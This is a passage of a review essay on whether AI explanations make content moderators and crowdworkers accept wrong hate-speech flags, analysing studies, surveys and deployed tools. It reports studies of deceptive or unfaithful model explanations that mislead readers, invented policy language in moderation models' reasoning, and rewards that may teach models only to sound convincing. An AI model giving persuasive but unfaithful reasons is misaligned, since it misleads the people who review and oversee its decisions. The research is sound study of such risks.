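The experts' success may be partly due to how the experiment defined a correct answer. The researchers chose the posts, defined the four options and wrote the expert explanations. Their sample explanation for a harmless post, "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate", nearly restates the rule for treating a post leniently. A participant could match the explanation to the rule without thinking much about the post. Carvallo and colleagues' intent labels had the same advantage.

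Like those labels, the explanations could still be useful to a platform with its own rules. But Zhang and colleagues hoped people would learn to see subtle prejudice, and people may instead have just followed the experts' verdicts. The experiment could have shown how far people would follow the explanations if the same two researchers had written equally polished ones for the wrong options.

Accuracy here also depends on whether participants share the researchers' view of what is prejudiced. Average accuracy ranged from 54.9% to 67.3% across political groups, and more liberal participants scored higher. That difference is more than twice the overall gain from expert explanations.

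### What happened when GPT-3.5 was wrong

GPT-3.5's explanations supported the correct label for all ten easy posts, nine of the ten harmless posts that looked toxic, and only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. The 2.4-point gain on subtly toxic posts therefore combines results from six posts where the explanation should have helped and four where it should have hurt.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the two sets separately, but their effects can be roughly estimated. If the six correct explanations helped as much as the experts' did (7.2 points), they would have raised the average by 4.3 points. The average actually rose by 2.4, so the four wrong explanations would have lowered it by 1.9 points, or about 4.8 points per post.

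In one example from the paper, a post insisted that a transgender woman is still a man. Without an explanation, 39.7% of people judged the post correctly. With GPT-3.5's explanation, which correctly identified the target and the implication, 60.2% did, slightly more than with the expert's explanation (58.1%).

The other post jokes that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. GPT-3.5 missed the implication that people there marry their relatives. It named no target and wrote that the post "Makes a joke about two unrelated websites." People answered correctly 55.4% of the time without an explanation, 39.8% with GPT-3.5's, and 60.0% with the expert's, which spelled out the stereotype.

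This example also helps to separate the effect of the reason from that of the verdict, which Wang and colleagues' experiment could not do. According to an earlier version of *BiasX*, GPT-3.5 also generated the target groups that were shown without an explanation. People in that condition presumably saw only that the Alabama joke had no target, and 52.7% of them still judged it correctly. Most of the drop in correct answers therefore seems to have come from the sentence about two websites. For the post about the transgender woman, the name of the group alone raised correct answers to 54.5%, and the explanatory sentence added less.

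The researchers picked these two posts out of 30 to illustrate their argument, so the other wrong explanations may have done less harm. Still, a drop of 15.6 points is larger than chance would usually produce with groups of this size.

GPT-3.5's explanations described four of the ten subtly toxic posts as harmless, but people did not seem to realise how much worse these explanations were than the experts'. Of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations, 77.1% agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those who saw the experts'.

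### What the two experiments say about wrong flags

The experiments suggest that written explanations usually make people more likely to choose the label the explanation supports, which tends to help when the label is correct and mislead when it is wrong. There were two exceptions. Wrong step-by-step explanations misled people much less, and GPT-3.5's explanations of harmless posts that looked toxic didn't make people more accurate, even though they were right nine times out of ten.

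For a moderator reviewing flagged posts, Wang and colleagues' study is more relevant than *BiasX*. At most one of GPT-3.5's five mistakes was a false positive, so *BiasX* is almost entirely about explanations that make toxic posts look harmless. The evidence that explanations can lead people to uphold a wrong flag comes mainly from Wang and colleagues, whose short explanations for "hateful" raised the ratings of harmless tweets by about half a point. It is unclear how many more posts people would have removed as a result, since participants didn't decide whether tweets should stay up.

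Neither experiment compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. GPT-3.5 wrote its reasons after its verdict, but the researchers did not need to test whether those reasons had influenced the verdict. The Alabama explanation may even have accurately described the mistake, if GPT-3.5 really did treat the joke as being only about two websites. It still misled people because it contained an innocent reading that they could accept without looking further.

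### Evidence from newer models

The closest recent experiment, in *ComplLLM*, used a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, that the researchers had trained to point out what an earlier rater might have missed. They showed 232 crowdworkers 28 conversations with a chatbot and asked whether the chatbot's last reply was toxic. Participants always saw a label from one demographic group of raters. For some conversations they also saw a short hint from the model, consisting of a category such as "promotes violence", an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

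People were right 60.9% of the time with these hints and 49.8% without them. Neither a bare toxic-or-not label from another version of the model (48.2%) nor a list of features that a different method had found in the text (48.0%) helped. This is better evidence than either 2023 study that a reason helps people more than the verdict alone. The hints also differ from an ordinary defence of a flag, because the researchers rewarded the model for adding information that would improve the decision, and the excerpt gave readers something to check.

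Unaided accuracy was surprisingly low, though. Across the whole dataset, the label that participants saw matched the majority opinion 84.7% of the time, so copying it should normally have scored far better than 50%. Either the 28 conversations were unusually difficult or people often rejected correct labels. The paper also doesn't report results separately for correct and wrong labels. If a written reason makes people follow a correct label they would otherwise have ignored, it may also make them follow a wrong one, and an average doesn't show how often that happened.

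Other recent studies give only indirect evidence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task strongly tended to adopt the labels that a language model suggested. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which presents a dataset of hateful posts that combine text and images, reports less cause for concern. Agreement between its annotators was 0.59 when they saw a model's labels and explanations and 0.57 on 500 new posts without them (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement should have been clearly higher with the model's help if the model had been pulling everyone towards its answer. But similar agreement doesn't show that the annotators would have chosen the same labels without help, and they had already worked with the model's hints before they labelled the new posts. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated explanations of wrong classifications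 lower for content but still found them fluent.

Better models should produce fewer wrong explanations. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-4, released in 2023, classified 80% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, compared with 60% for GPT-3.5. If right and wrong explanations had the same effects as in the rough calculation above, the average gain on those posts would double from 2.4 points to 4.8. But each wrong explanation might mislead people more, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on posts where the wrong reading is more tempting, and the model will write a better argument for that reading.

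## Surveys of how people rate explanations

Ratings are cheaper to collect than decisions, so many studies ask people what they think of an explanation. Participants read a post with an explanation and score it, often from 1 to 5, for qualities such as clarity, helpfulness or trustworthiness. The scores are useful to developers of moderation tools, because moderators may ignore explanations they find confusing or tiring. But people who only rate an explanation don't have to decide whether the post stays up, so their ratings can't show whether they would have noticed that the classifier had flagged it wrongly.

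### What people are rating

Readers are good judges of whether an explanation is clear. Judging whether it is correct is harder, because they need to know how the post should be labelled. They also can't tell just by reading an explanation whether it is faithful to how the classifier made its prediction.

Survey questions about trust usually concern the whole system. Meske and Bunde (2022), in *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I think I can trust the user interface for hate speech detection". If a classifier is right nine times out of ten, a moderator could reasonably agree with this statement and still reject the classifier's flag on the parking post.

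Surveys also define "persuasiveness" differently. *PEACE 2.0* (2026) defines it as the ability to convince the person who wrote a hateful post and make bystanders more sympathetic. In the GPT-3 study by Wang and colleagues, it meant how persuasive the reader found the explanation.

How much trust people report can also depend on how researchers ask. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, 99 people trusted deliberately false explanations less when they ranked several responses side by side. When they scored each response separately, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between honest explanations, false explanations and no explanation. Moderators normally see one explanation per flag, so scoring responses separately is closer to their situation.

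### How explanations change stated trust

Meske and Bunde showed one group of 180 people a moderation interface with a classifier's prediction and confidence. Another 180 saw the same interface with the most important words highlighted. All were crowdworkers with some experience moderating on social media.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.39 | 3.94 |
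| Informativeness | 3.25 | 3.89 |
| Understanding of the process | 3.61 | 3.92 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 3.56 | 2.51 |

If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with highlights would give the higher trust score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The largest change was in mental effort, which is consistent with Carton and colleagues' finding that highlights saved time. However, the task would also feel easier to people who had stopped checking the rest of the post.

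It is unclear whether the extra trust was warranted. In a test on 790 posts, 28 of the classifier's 168 flags were wrong, and it missed 79 of the 219 hateful posts. The paper's text swaps the two kinds of error, as its precision and recall figures show. Meske and Bunde acknowledge that they did not assess task performance. They also seem to have recruited the two groups for separate experiments instead of assigning people at random, so some of the difference could come from who signed up.

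In surveys that compare formats, people tend to prefer written explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which is about fake reviews, people compared highlights with explanations written by a language model and preferred the written ones on all six qualities surveyed, including trust and persuasiveness. The results were more even in *Explaining in context* (2026), which is about Arabic hate speech. People found both text and highlights more informative than other formats. Adding a pie chart beside the text made people look at the explanation for longer but did not necessarily make it seem more informative.

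People don't trust every explanation, though. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy a system would be if it explained its classifications in writing. The participants then spent up to an hour assessing explanations that four open models from 2022 and 2023 (FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca, mT0 and Llama 2) had written for a sample of 70 posts, and answered the questions again. The study reports that the ratings fell by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness.

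The second figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Roughly a third of the participants ended on the lowest trust score, 1. Even if everyone else had chosen 2, the average would have been 1.67, and trust would have had to start at an average of 4.67 to fall by 64.32%. But most participants seem to have started at 3 or 4. Trust clearly fell a lot, but the exact percentage is doubtful.

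People first rated an imagined system, so the drop in ratings measures how far these particular models fell short of their expectations. Four of the 15 participants named logical errors, such as contradictions, as the most common fault, and three named vagueness. A reader can see such faults without knowing the classifier. Newer models make fewer of them, which should raise ratings whether or not the explanations are faithful or the predictions are correct.

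### Trust in wrong classifications

The most direct survey evidence on misplaced trust comes from Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis. Eight people rated 100 classified posts in four versions:

- BERT's label alone
- an explanation that a GPT model wrote without BERT's label
- a GPT explanation based on BERT's label
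- a GPT explanation that also used SHAP values for the words

They scored each version for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, which makes 9,600 ratings (8 × 100 × 4 × 3).

All three kinds of GPT explanation scored higher than the bare label on every scale, with effect sizes from 0.48 to 0.67. These differences are less impressive given that a bare label contains no explanation to rate. More worryingly, average trust in wrong classifications was 96% to 98% of average trust in right ones. For example, if right classifications averaged 3.5 out of 5, wrong ones would average between 3.36 and 3.43. If the ratings also had a spread of about one point, adding an explanation would have affected trust several times as much as whether the classification was correct.

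That does not prove that the explanations hid the errors, because people may have been unable to tell which labels were wrong even without an explanation. To blame the explanations, one would have to show that errors lowered trust more when people saw only a label.

Eight raters are also very few. Rating many posts makes the averages for those eight people precise, but it can't show whether other people share their preferences. Even if all eight preferred GPT's explanations, a simple test that counted each person once would give a p-value of about 0.008, which is far weaker evidence than the p < 0.001 that Aziz reports.

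Other evidence is mixed. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong. But the 18 annotators in *Explain the Flag* gave explanations of wrong classifications lower scores for content. They had helped build the test dataset, and the survey told them to consider correctness. People may be better at marking down a bad explanation when they have practice judging posts for hate speech. Moderators have that practice, but they may not have time to form their own view before they read the explanation.

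### Ratings of faithfulness

Aziz also concludes that people could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because their faithfulness ratings correlated at less than 0.03 with a "ground-truth faithfulness" score. But the score relies on HateXplain's human rationales, which contain no information about what BERT used to make its predictions. Researchers normally treat overlap with such rationales as a measure of plausibility, as in *X-MuTeST* (2026), a benchmark in Hindi, Telugu and English.

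A score like this can make a careful participant look mistaken. On the parking post, an explanation that wrongly singled out "idiots" could get a high faithfulness score, even though a participant would be right to doubt it. The score also can't cover harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flagged, because HateXplain has no rationales for them.

The near-zero correlation therefore suggests that people's ratings did not depend on whether an explanation matched the words annotators had marked. It is little evidence of whether people can detect unfaithful explanations. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found a similar mismatch between annotators and participants when they turned annotations from HateXplain and another dataset into reference explanations. Their participants did not consider 38.55% of these explanations to be good.

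A better comparison in Aziz's study is between explanations GPT wrote from BERT's label alone and those it wrote with SHAP values as well. The SHAP values gave GPT at least an approximation of how BERT had reached the label. Adding them raised people's faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points, a small change in the right direction. But the ratings may have risen only because explanations that refer to the weight of each word look more technical. Giving GPT the SHAP values from a different post would have helped to test this.

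*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives stronger evidence that such ratings can be misleading, although the study used difficult science and mathematics exam problems. The language model DeepSeek R1 solved the problems. Some participants saw the reasoning R1 wrote before answering, and others saw a defence of its answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. People said the defence helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's reasoning, even though V3 had not produced that answer. R1's reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached the answer either.

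Many people may not want a faithful explanation. Of the 15 researchers in Di Bonaventura and colleagues' study, 11 wanted explanations to follow human reasoning and only three wanted them to follow the model's. One wanted an explanation to "guide my own reasoning". This is reasonable for someone judging a post, and it agrees with Fok and Weld's view that explanations should help people check an answer. But a developer who used such preferences to choose between systems would be selecting for plausibility.

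### When ratings and decisions diverge

Huang, Kwak and An (2023) collected both ratings and judgements in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*. They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 795 tweets from a dataset of implicit hate and asked it to classify each one and give a one-sentence reason. Crowdworkers then rated explanations for 100 of the tweets. ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 out of 7 for clarity, compared with 4.68 for explanations written by people. The two did not differ significantly in informativeness. The human explanations were brief statements of what a tweet implied, which may be why ChatGPT's full sentences seemed clearer.

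The results for judgements look quite different. ChatGPT had classified 159 of the tweets as harmless or uncertain, and crowdworkers judged these again. An answer of "hateful" counted as +1, "not hateful" as −1 and "unsure" as 0.

| What crowdworkers saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tweet only | −0.41 |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 |
| Tweet and human explanation | 0.29 |

The human explanations moved the average from −0.41 to 0.29, a change of 0.70. ChatGPT's moved it from −0.41 to −0.52, a change of 0.11, although people had rated them as clearer. Huang and colleagues call the human explanations less convincing because 0.29 is closer to zero than −0.52. The change from −0.41 measures influence better, even though people already leaned towards ChatGPT's view and had less room to move that way.

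Huang and colleagues also warn that ChatGPT's explanations reinforce people's opinions and could mislead them when ChatGPT is wrong. The warning is sensible, but their evidence is weaker than they report. They give a *t* statistic of −13.75 for the change in average score from −0.41 to −0.52, and anything beyond about 2 in either direction is significant. Each tweet's score is the average of three answers, so the possible scores are a third of a point apart. With averages of −0.41 and −0.52, such scores must vary enough to keep *t* below about 7 in size. With a realistic spread of 0.5, *t* would be about 2, which is borderline. A value of 13.75 would fit the comparison with human explanations much better, so they may have mixed up the two tests.

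In this study, the ratings and judgements came from different samples of tweets. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) collected both from the same people, though the task was to judge the fat content of meals from photographs. Each of 65 crowdworkers used two simulated AI systems, one that explained its recommendations by listing the ingredients it had recognised and one that showed similar plates of food. People trusted the system that listed ingredients more (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), but when the recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly less often with it (48% against 63%). They did about equally well with both systems when the recommendation was correct, so choosing between the designs by survey would have meant choosing the one that made errors harder to catch.

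Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists tiring to check and accepted the recommendation instead, while still seeing the lists as a sign of competence. This is only a guess, but something similar could happen with a long written explanation of why a post was flagged.

Explanations that people rate as more helpful sometimes also lead to better decisions. Carvallo and colleagues' intent highlights got higher helpfulness ratings than random highlights and also made people more accurate. In Palod and colleagues' exam study, participants accepted R1's answer more often when they found its reasoning helpful (86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful), but they judged the answer correctly less often (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

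The size of the link between trust and reliance is uncertain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often (correlation 0.425). But participants were given different kinds of help, and within three of these groups the correlation was negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. Both results could be true if the groups differed greatly in average trust and in how often they agreed with the AI, but an error in the analysis is also possible. One participant's comment suggests why trust might still matter: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

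Another difficulty is when to ask people about their trust. Someone who has just upheld a flag has a reason to say they trust the classifier, so the decision may influence their rating. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this by comparing the trust people report after one decision with their response to the AI's advice on the next. The same comparison in moderation could test whether people who report more trust in a classifier after reading a convincing explanation are more likely to uphold the next wrong flag.

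## Professional moderators and systems in use

Crowdworkers may accept a bad explanation because they barely know the rules or have little reason to care about the answer. Professional moderators apply a platform's rules all day, but researchers have seldom run experiments with them. The main exception is *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), in which Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested explanations on 25 Snapchat moderators. Some of the explanations looked sensible but supported wrong flags, which is the case that matters most for misplaced trust.

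### Policy rules and tagged words

All the moderators had experience with abusive posts. Each judged 2,400 posts from PLEAD, a dataset in which annotators marked who a hateful post attacks and how. They saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on particular words. For the parking post, the rule might be a general definition of hate speech. The tags might mark "gay" as a protected characteristic, the couple as the target and "idiots" as an insult.

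The researchers varied the order of the three settings and rotated the posts among them. They asked moderators to judge the post, not the explanation, and told them they were being timed.

| | Policy rule | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
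| Moderators who preferred this kind | 2 | 21 |
| Used it consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Looked at it only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Ignored it | 3 | 2 |

The tags cut the average time per post, 18.14 seconds, by 7.4%. That saves 18 minutes over 800 posts, which take about four hours. The policy rules saved no time, probably because the moderators already knew them.

The time saving is less certain than the reported p-value of below 0.001 suggests. All seven moderators who saw the tags in the last round were significantly faster with them. Of the nine who saw them in the first round, only two were faster and three were slower, as Calabrese and colleagues show in an appendix. Practice probably explains much of this difference, since nearly half of the moderators found the posts different from their usual ones. The order was almost balanced, so practice shouldn't have created the average saving.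 But the statistical model assumes that tags changed everyone's speed by the same amount, and they didn't, so the true margin of error is wider.

### Wrong flags with sensible explanations

In each setting, 80 of the 800 posts broke no rule. Another 80 were hateful but, in settings with explanations, came with a wrong one. The researchers used no classifier and instead edited PLEAD's human annotations, inventing some tags and deleting others.

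In one harmless post, a woman repeats an insult about women and tells whoever said it to shut up. The researchers removed the tag that marked "shut up" as a rejection of the insult. Only the insult and its target were still tagged, so the post looked like an attack. Classifiers also mistake quoted slurs for attacks.

Only the harmless posts test for overreliance, in which an explanation convinces moderators of a wrong verdict. One of the hateful posts calls people in Muslim countries terrorists and mentions the writer's trans boyfriend in passing. The altered tags marked the boyfriend as the target, but a moderator who believed them would still have correctly answered "violation". Posts like this can only test whether a bad reason makes moderators reject a correct flag.

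Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy on all the posts, on the harmless ones, or on the hateful ones with wrong explanations. The result for the harmless posts is encouraging because 15 of the 25 moderators said they used the tags consistently, so the moderators can't all have avoided the planted errors by ignoring the tags.

How encouraging this result is depends on how large an effect the study could have missed. In each setting, the 25 moderators each judged 80 harmless posts, for a total of 2,000 judgements. If the researchers pooled these judgements, a change of about three percentage points would have been significant. If they compared the moderators' individual scores, and those scores typically varied by 15 points, the change would have needed to be about eight points. Calabrese and colleagues report only a chart of each moderator's accuracy and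 a note that the test statistic, *z*, was below 2. But they released the moderators' anonymised judgements, so someone could calculate how often the tags led to a wrong "violation" verdict.

Only 80 of the 800 posts were harmless, so a moderator could score 90% by upholding every flag. When shown no explanations, the moderators scored between 73.13% and 92.13%. The lowest scorer made 215 mistakes, so at least 135 of them were posts that the moderator let through but the dataset labelled as violations.

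That moderator was hardly upholding flags by default. Some of the "mistakes" may also be errors in the dataset, which crowdworkers labeled. Platforms, by contrast, treat professional moderators' decisions as correct. The researchers adjusted the labels to cover threats and insults that Snapchat bans even when they attack no protected group, but the moderators may still have read Snapchat's policy differently.

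### Why professionals might resist, and why the study might miss an effect

A moderator who knows the policy by heart can decide before looking at the explanation, and then uses it mostly to check that decision. Some moderators complained that the tags were inaccurate and that they still had to read the whole post for context, although a platform would want them to read it anyway.

Other research gives some support to the idea that professionals are harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The four studies that found no such bias all used experts on tasks from their own field. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias than studies with crowdworkers did. However, there are few of these studies,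 they come from several fields, and the survey reports nine studies with automation bias but describes ten.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from trusting wrong predictions, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis, and concludes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. The Snapchat moderators could reject a flag as easily as uphold it, by choosing "No violation". The same misleading tags could cause more errors if a platform asks moderators to justify each rejection.

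The experiment also lacked the pressure of an ordinary shift. Moderators knew they were in a study, and their decisions had no effect on real users. The unfamiliar posts may have made them read more carefully than usual, though a moderator who doesn't recognise some slang could rely more on the tags.

The mix of right and wrong explanations also matters. A fifth of the explanations were wrong, and some moderators noticed. If errors were much rarer, moderators might stop looking for them. The researchers worried instead that obvious errors would make moderators ignore the tags altogether, because the best available software for producing such tags scored only about 53 out of 100. They therefore edited the wrong explanations by hand to make them more believable. This makes the result more reassuring than if moderators had only rejected obviously wrong explanations, but it applies only to short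 tags written by people. A language model can write a whole sentence defending the wrong verdict, and nobody seems to have run the same test on professionals with full-sentence explanations.

The tags' effect on accuracy may also depend on who reads them. Similar tags raised accuracy in the study by Carvallo and colleagues, who recruited people through a crowdwork site. The Snapchat moderators may have had less to learn from tags, but no study has compared the two groups directly.

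### What deployed tools show reviewers

Most large platforms keep their review software private, but anyone can inspect Coop, a free review tool from ROOST, an organisation that builds open-source safety software. According to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*, reviewers see the post, the user's history, related reports, classifier scores and the rules that the post triggered. This information shows when a classifier gave a high score, but not why. When ROOST released this version in February 2026, "AI assistance" was on its list of future features.

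Some tools explain their decisions by reference to a written policy. OpenAI tested one such tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, with Discord, ROOST and SafetyKit, among others, before releasing it in October 2025. OpenAI's announcement does not describe moderators reading the model's reasoning during reviews.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were supposed to apply. Such a mistake is easier to catch than a highlight on the wrong word if the reader knows the policy. An experienced moderator might notice an invented rule at once, but a new moderator might learn it as if it were real. The larger model matched the correct labels for every policy it had to apply in only 46.3% of test cases. One wrong label out of several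 counts as a failure in that test, so the model's error rate on a single hate speech policy should be much lower.

Training a moderation model to reach correct verdicts doesn't automatically teach it to give good reasons. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* describes research in which a model was rewarded only for accuracy. During training, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and sometimes became meaningless. A developer could reward longer or clearer reasons, but there is no automatic way to check whether a reason applies the policy properly, as a compiler checks code, so the reward may only teach the model to sound convincing.

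Companies that sell moderation software have another motive for providing written reasons, which is to help platforms justify their decisions to regulators. Checkstep, for example, argues that an AI review should cite the exact policy clause and the evidence in the post so that the platform can defend the decision. These citations would give a moderator something to check, but they would also make a wrong removal easier to defend. A regulator, like the moderator, would have to judge whether a convincing explanation was correct.

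*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, similarly recommends that language models give human experts reasons in hard cases and point them to relevant policy clauses.

In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built a system for Reddit's volunteer moderators. Several small language models vote on whether to remove a comment, and GPT-4o then explains the outcome. The researchers checked by hand that the explanations matched the system's record of which models it had consulted and how they voted. This is a useful test of whether an explanation reports the vote faithfully, but an explanation could pass it and still be wrong about why a particular model voted for removal.

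### Error rates with and without explanations

No platform appears to have published its moderators' error rates on hate speech with and without explanations. The nearest comparison is a study of video review, *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which tested hints on Google reviewers who regularly work on live queues. One version showed a graph of where a video was likely to break certain policies. Another also marked specific segments and named the suspected violation, which reviewers could accept or reject. Like the Snapchat tags, these hints point to a place and label it without giving an argument.

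Two ordinary reviewers and one expert judged each video, and the researchers treated the expert's verdict as correct. On videos with hints, the graph raised precision (the share of reviewers' violation verdicts that were right) by 4.24% and recall (the share of violating videos they caught) by 3.64%. Adding the marked segments raised precision by a further 7.02% and recall by 14.30%. These are relative changes, and the paper gives no starting rates, so readers cannot calculate how many mistakes the reviewers made.

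If the hints had mainly led people to accept false alarms, precision should have fallen. However, the experts seem to have had the hints too, since Deodhar and colleagues describe them as looking beyond the hints. If a bad hint misled both an expert and an ordinary reviewer, their shared mistake would have counted as a correct decision.

Reviewers accepted 35% of the hints, and the software was set so that at least 40% would be right. Deodhar and colleagues also argue from these figures that reviewers did not accept hints blindly, but the totals don't show which hints they accepted. If 40 of 100 hints were right, reviewers who accepted 35 could have picked 35 right ones, or 20 right ones and 15 wrong ones. A better sign is that 56% of the segments reviewers marked did not overlap with any hint, so they evidently kept looking elsewhere. This is reassuring given Carton and colleagues' concern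 that people neglect whatever the software leaves unmarked.

The figures that platforms regularly publish do not show whether explanations lead moderators to trust wrong predictions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* estimates that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That content amounted to hundreds of billions of items, most of which no moderator saw. If the total were 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million wrong removals. According to Social Media Today, TikTok confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions as correct in a report on late 2025, but no human reviewer was involved in those decisions, so an explanation could not have helped or misled one.

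Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes checking the decisions of the company's newer AI systems against those of its most experienced reviewers. It reports that one system for detecting sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta has since said that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average. Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) quotes that statement alongside complaints from employees that the systems miss nuance and remove harmless posts. None of these comparisons specifies what explanations, if any, the human reviewers saw.

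Language models have already replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta says people will still make the most complex decisions. If so, the flagged posts that moderators still review will be harder to judge on average than those in most experiments, and wrong explanations may be harder to recognise.

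More data may come from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged the company to publish its test results. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces a study that draws on confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board has asked for evidence on how such systems compare with human review and when they should pass a post to a person. It has not specifically asked whether the explanations these systems give make reviewers more likely to accept mistakes.

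A large platform could test whether explanations lead moderators to uphold more wrong flags, with fairly little work, by hiding the explanations from a random half of its reviews. Suppose 20% of flags are wrong and moderators uphold 40% of those without an explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%, the platform would need about 1,530 wrong flags in each half, or 7,650 flags in each half counting the correct ones. At the Snapchat moderators' average pace, reviewing both halves would take about 77 hours in total. The test would take more work than this because moderators differ and experts would have to recheck the decisions without seeing the explanations. But Google already had 150 expert reviewers doing quality checks in 2022.

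## Experiments on other text judgements

Product reviews, news headlines and exam questions mostly have answers that researchers can look up, which makes it easier to count how often an explanation leads people to accept a wrong prediction. But hate speech labels are often disputed, so tasks with clear answers are less like moderation.

### Reviews and law-school questions

Much of the later work builds on *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020), although its models are now long out of date. Crowdworkers either judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some saw only the answer and confidence of an AI built on RoBERTa. Others also saw LIME highlights on the reviews, or a written reason of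 up to two sentences for the exam answer. One of the researchers wrote these reasons by condensing a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and inventing an equally polished argument for each wrong one.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people had little to gain by deferring to the AI. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. For the reviews, the researchers also paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

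People judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. But on beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues show these effects mainly in a chart, so the exact sizes are hard to state. Their pilot study, which used a simpler classifier, had found the same pattern.

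An average can hide such a split. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the eight it got wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also replaced LIME's highlights with short phrases that a researcher had picked for being convincing and that had no connection to how the classifier worked. More people called these phrases useful (53% against 38% on beer reviews), but accuracy did not improve significantly.

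The book reviews were an exception, as highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered exam questions.

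These results apply best to posts that most moderators would judge the same way, because the researchers removed ambiguous reviews. Participants also learned after every answer whether they were right, which moderators rarely do.

### What a reason adds to a wrong verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how wrong reasons written by a language model affect people's judgements. People rated how true 20 statements were, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason that GPT-3 had written to support it. The researchers had filtered these reasons for quality, so they were better than GPT-3's usual output. In total, 589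 people judged news headlines and 610 judged trivia.

The averages below follow from the coefficients of the study's regression model.

| Average belief after the verdict (1 to 5) | Right verdict alone | Wrong verdict alone | Wrong verdict with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

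When people saw only a wrong verdict, they still believed the true headlines slightly more than the false ones, but when the wrong verdict came with a reason, they believed the false headlines more. GPT-3's short explanations had produced a similar reversal in ratings of hateful tweets.

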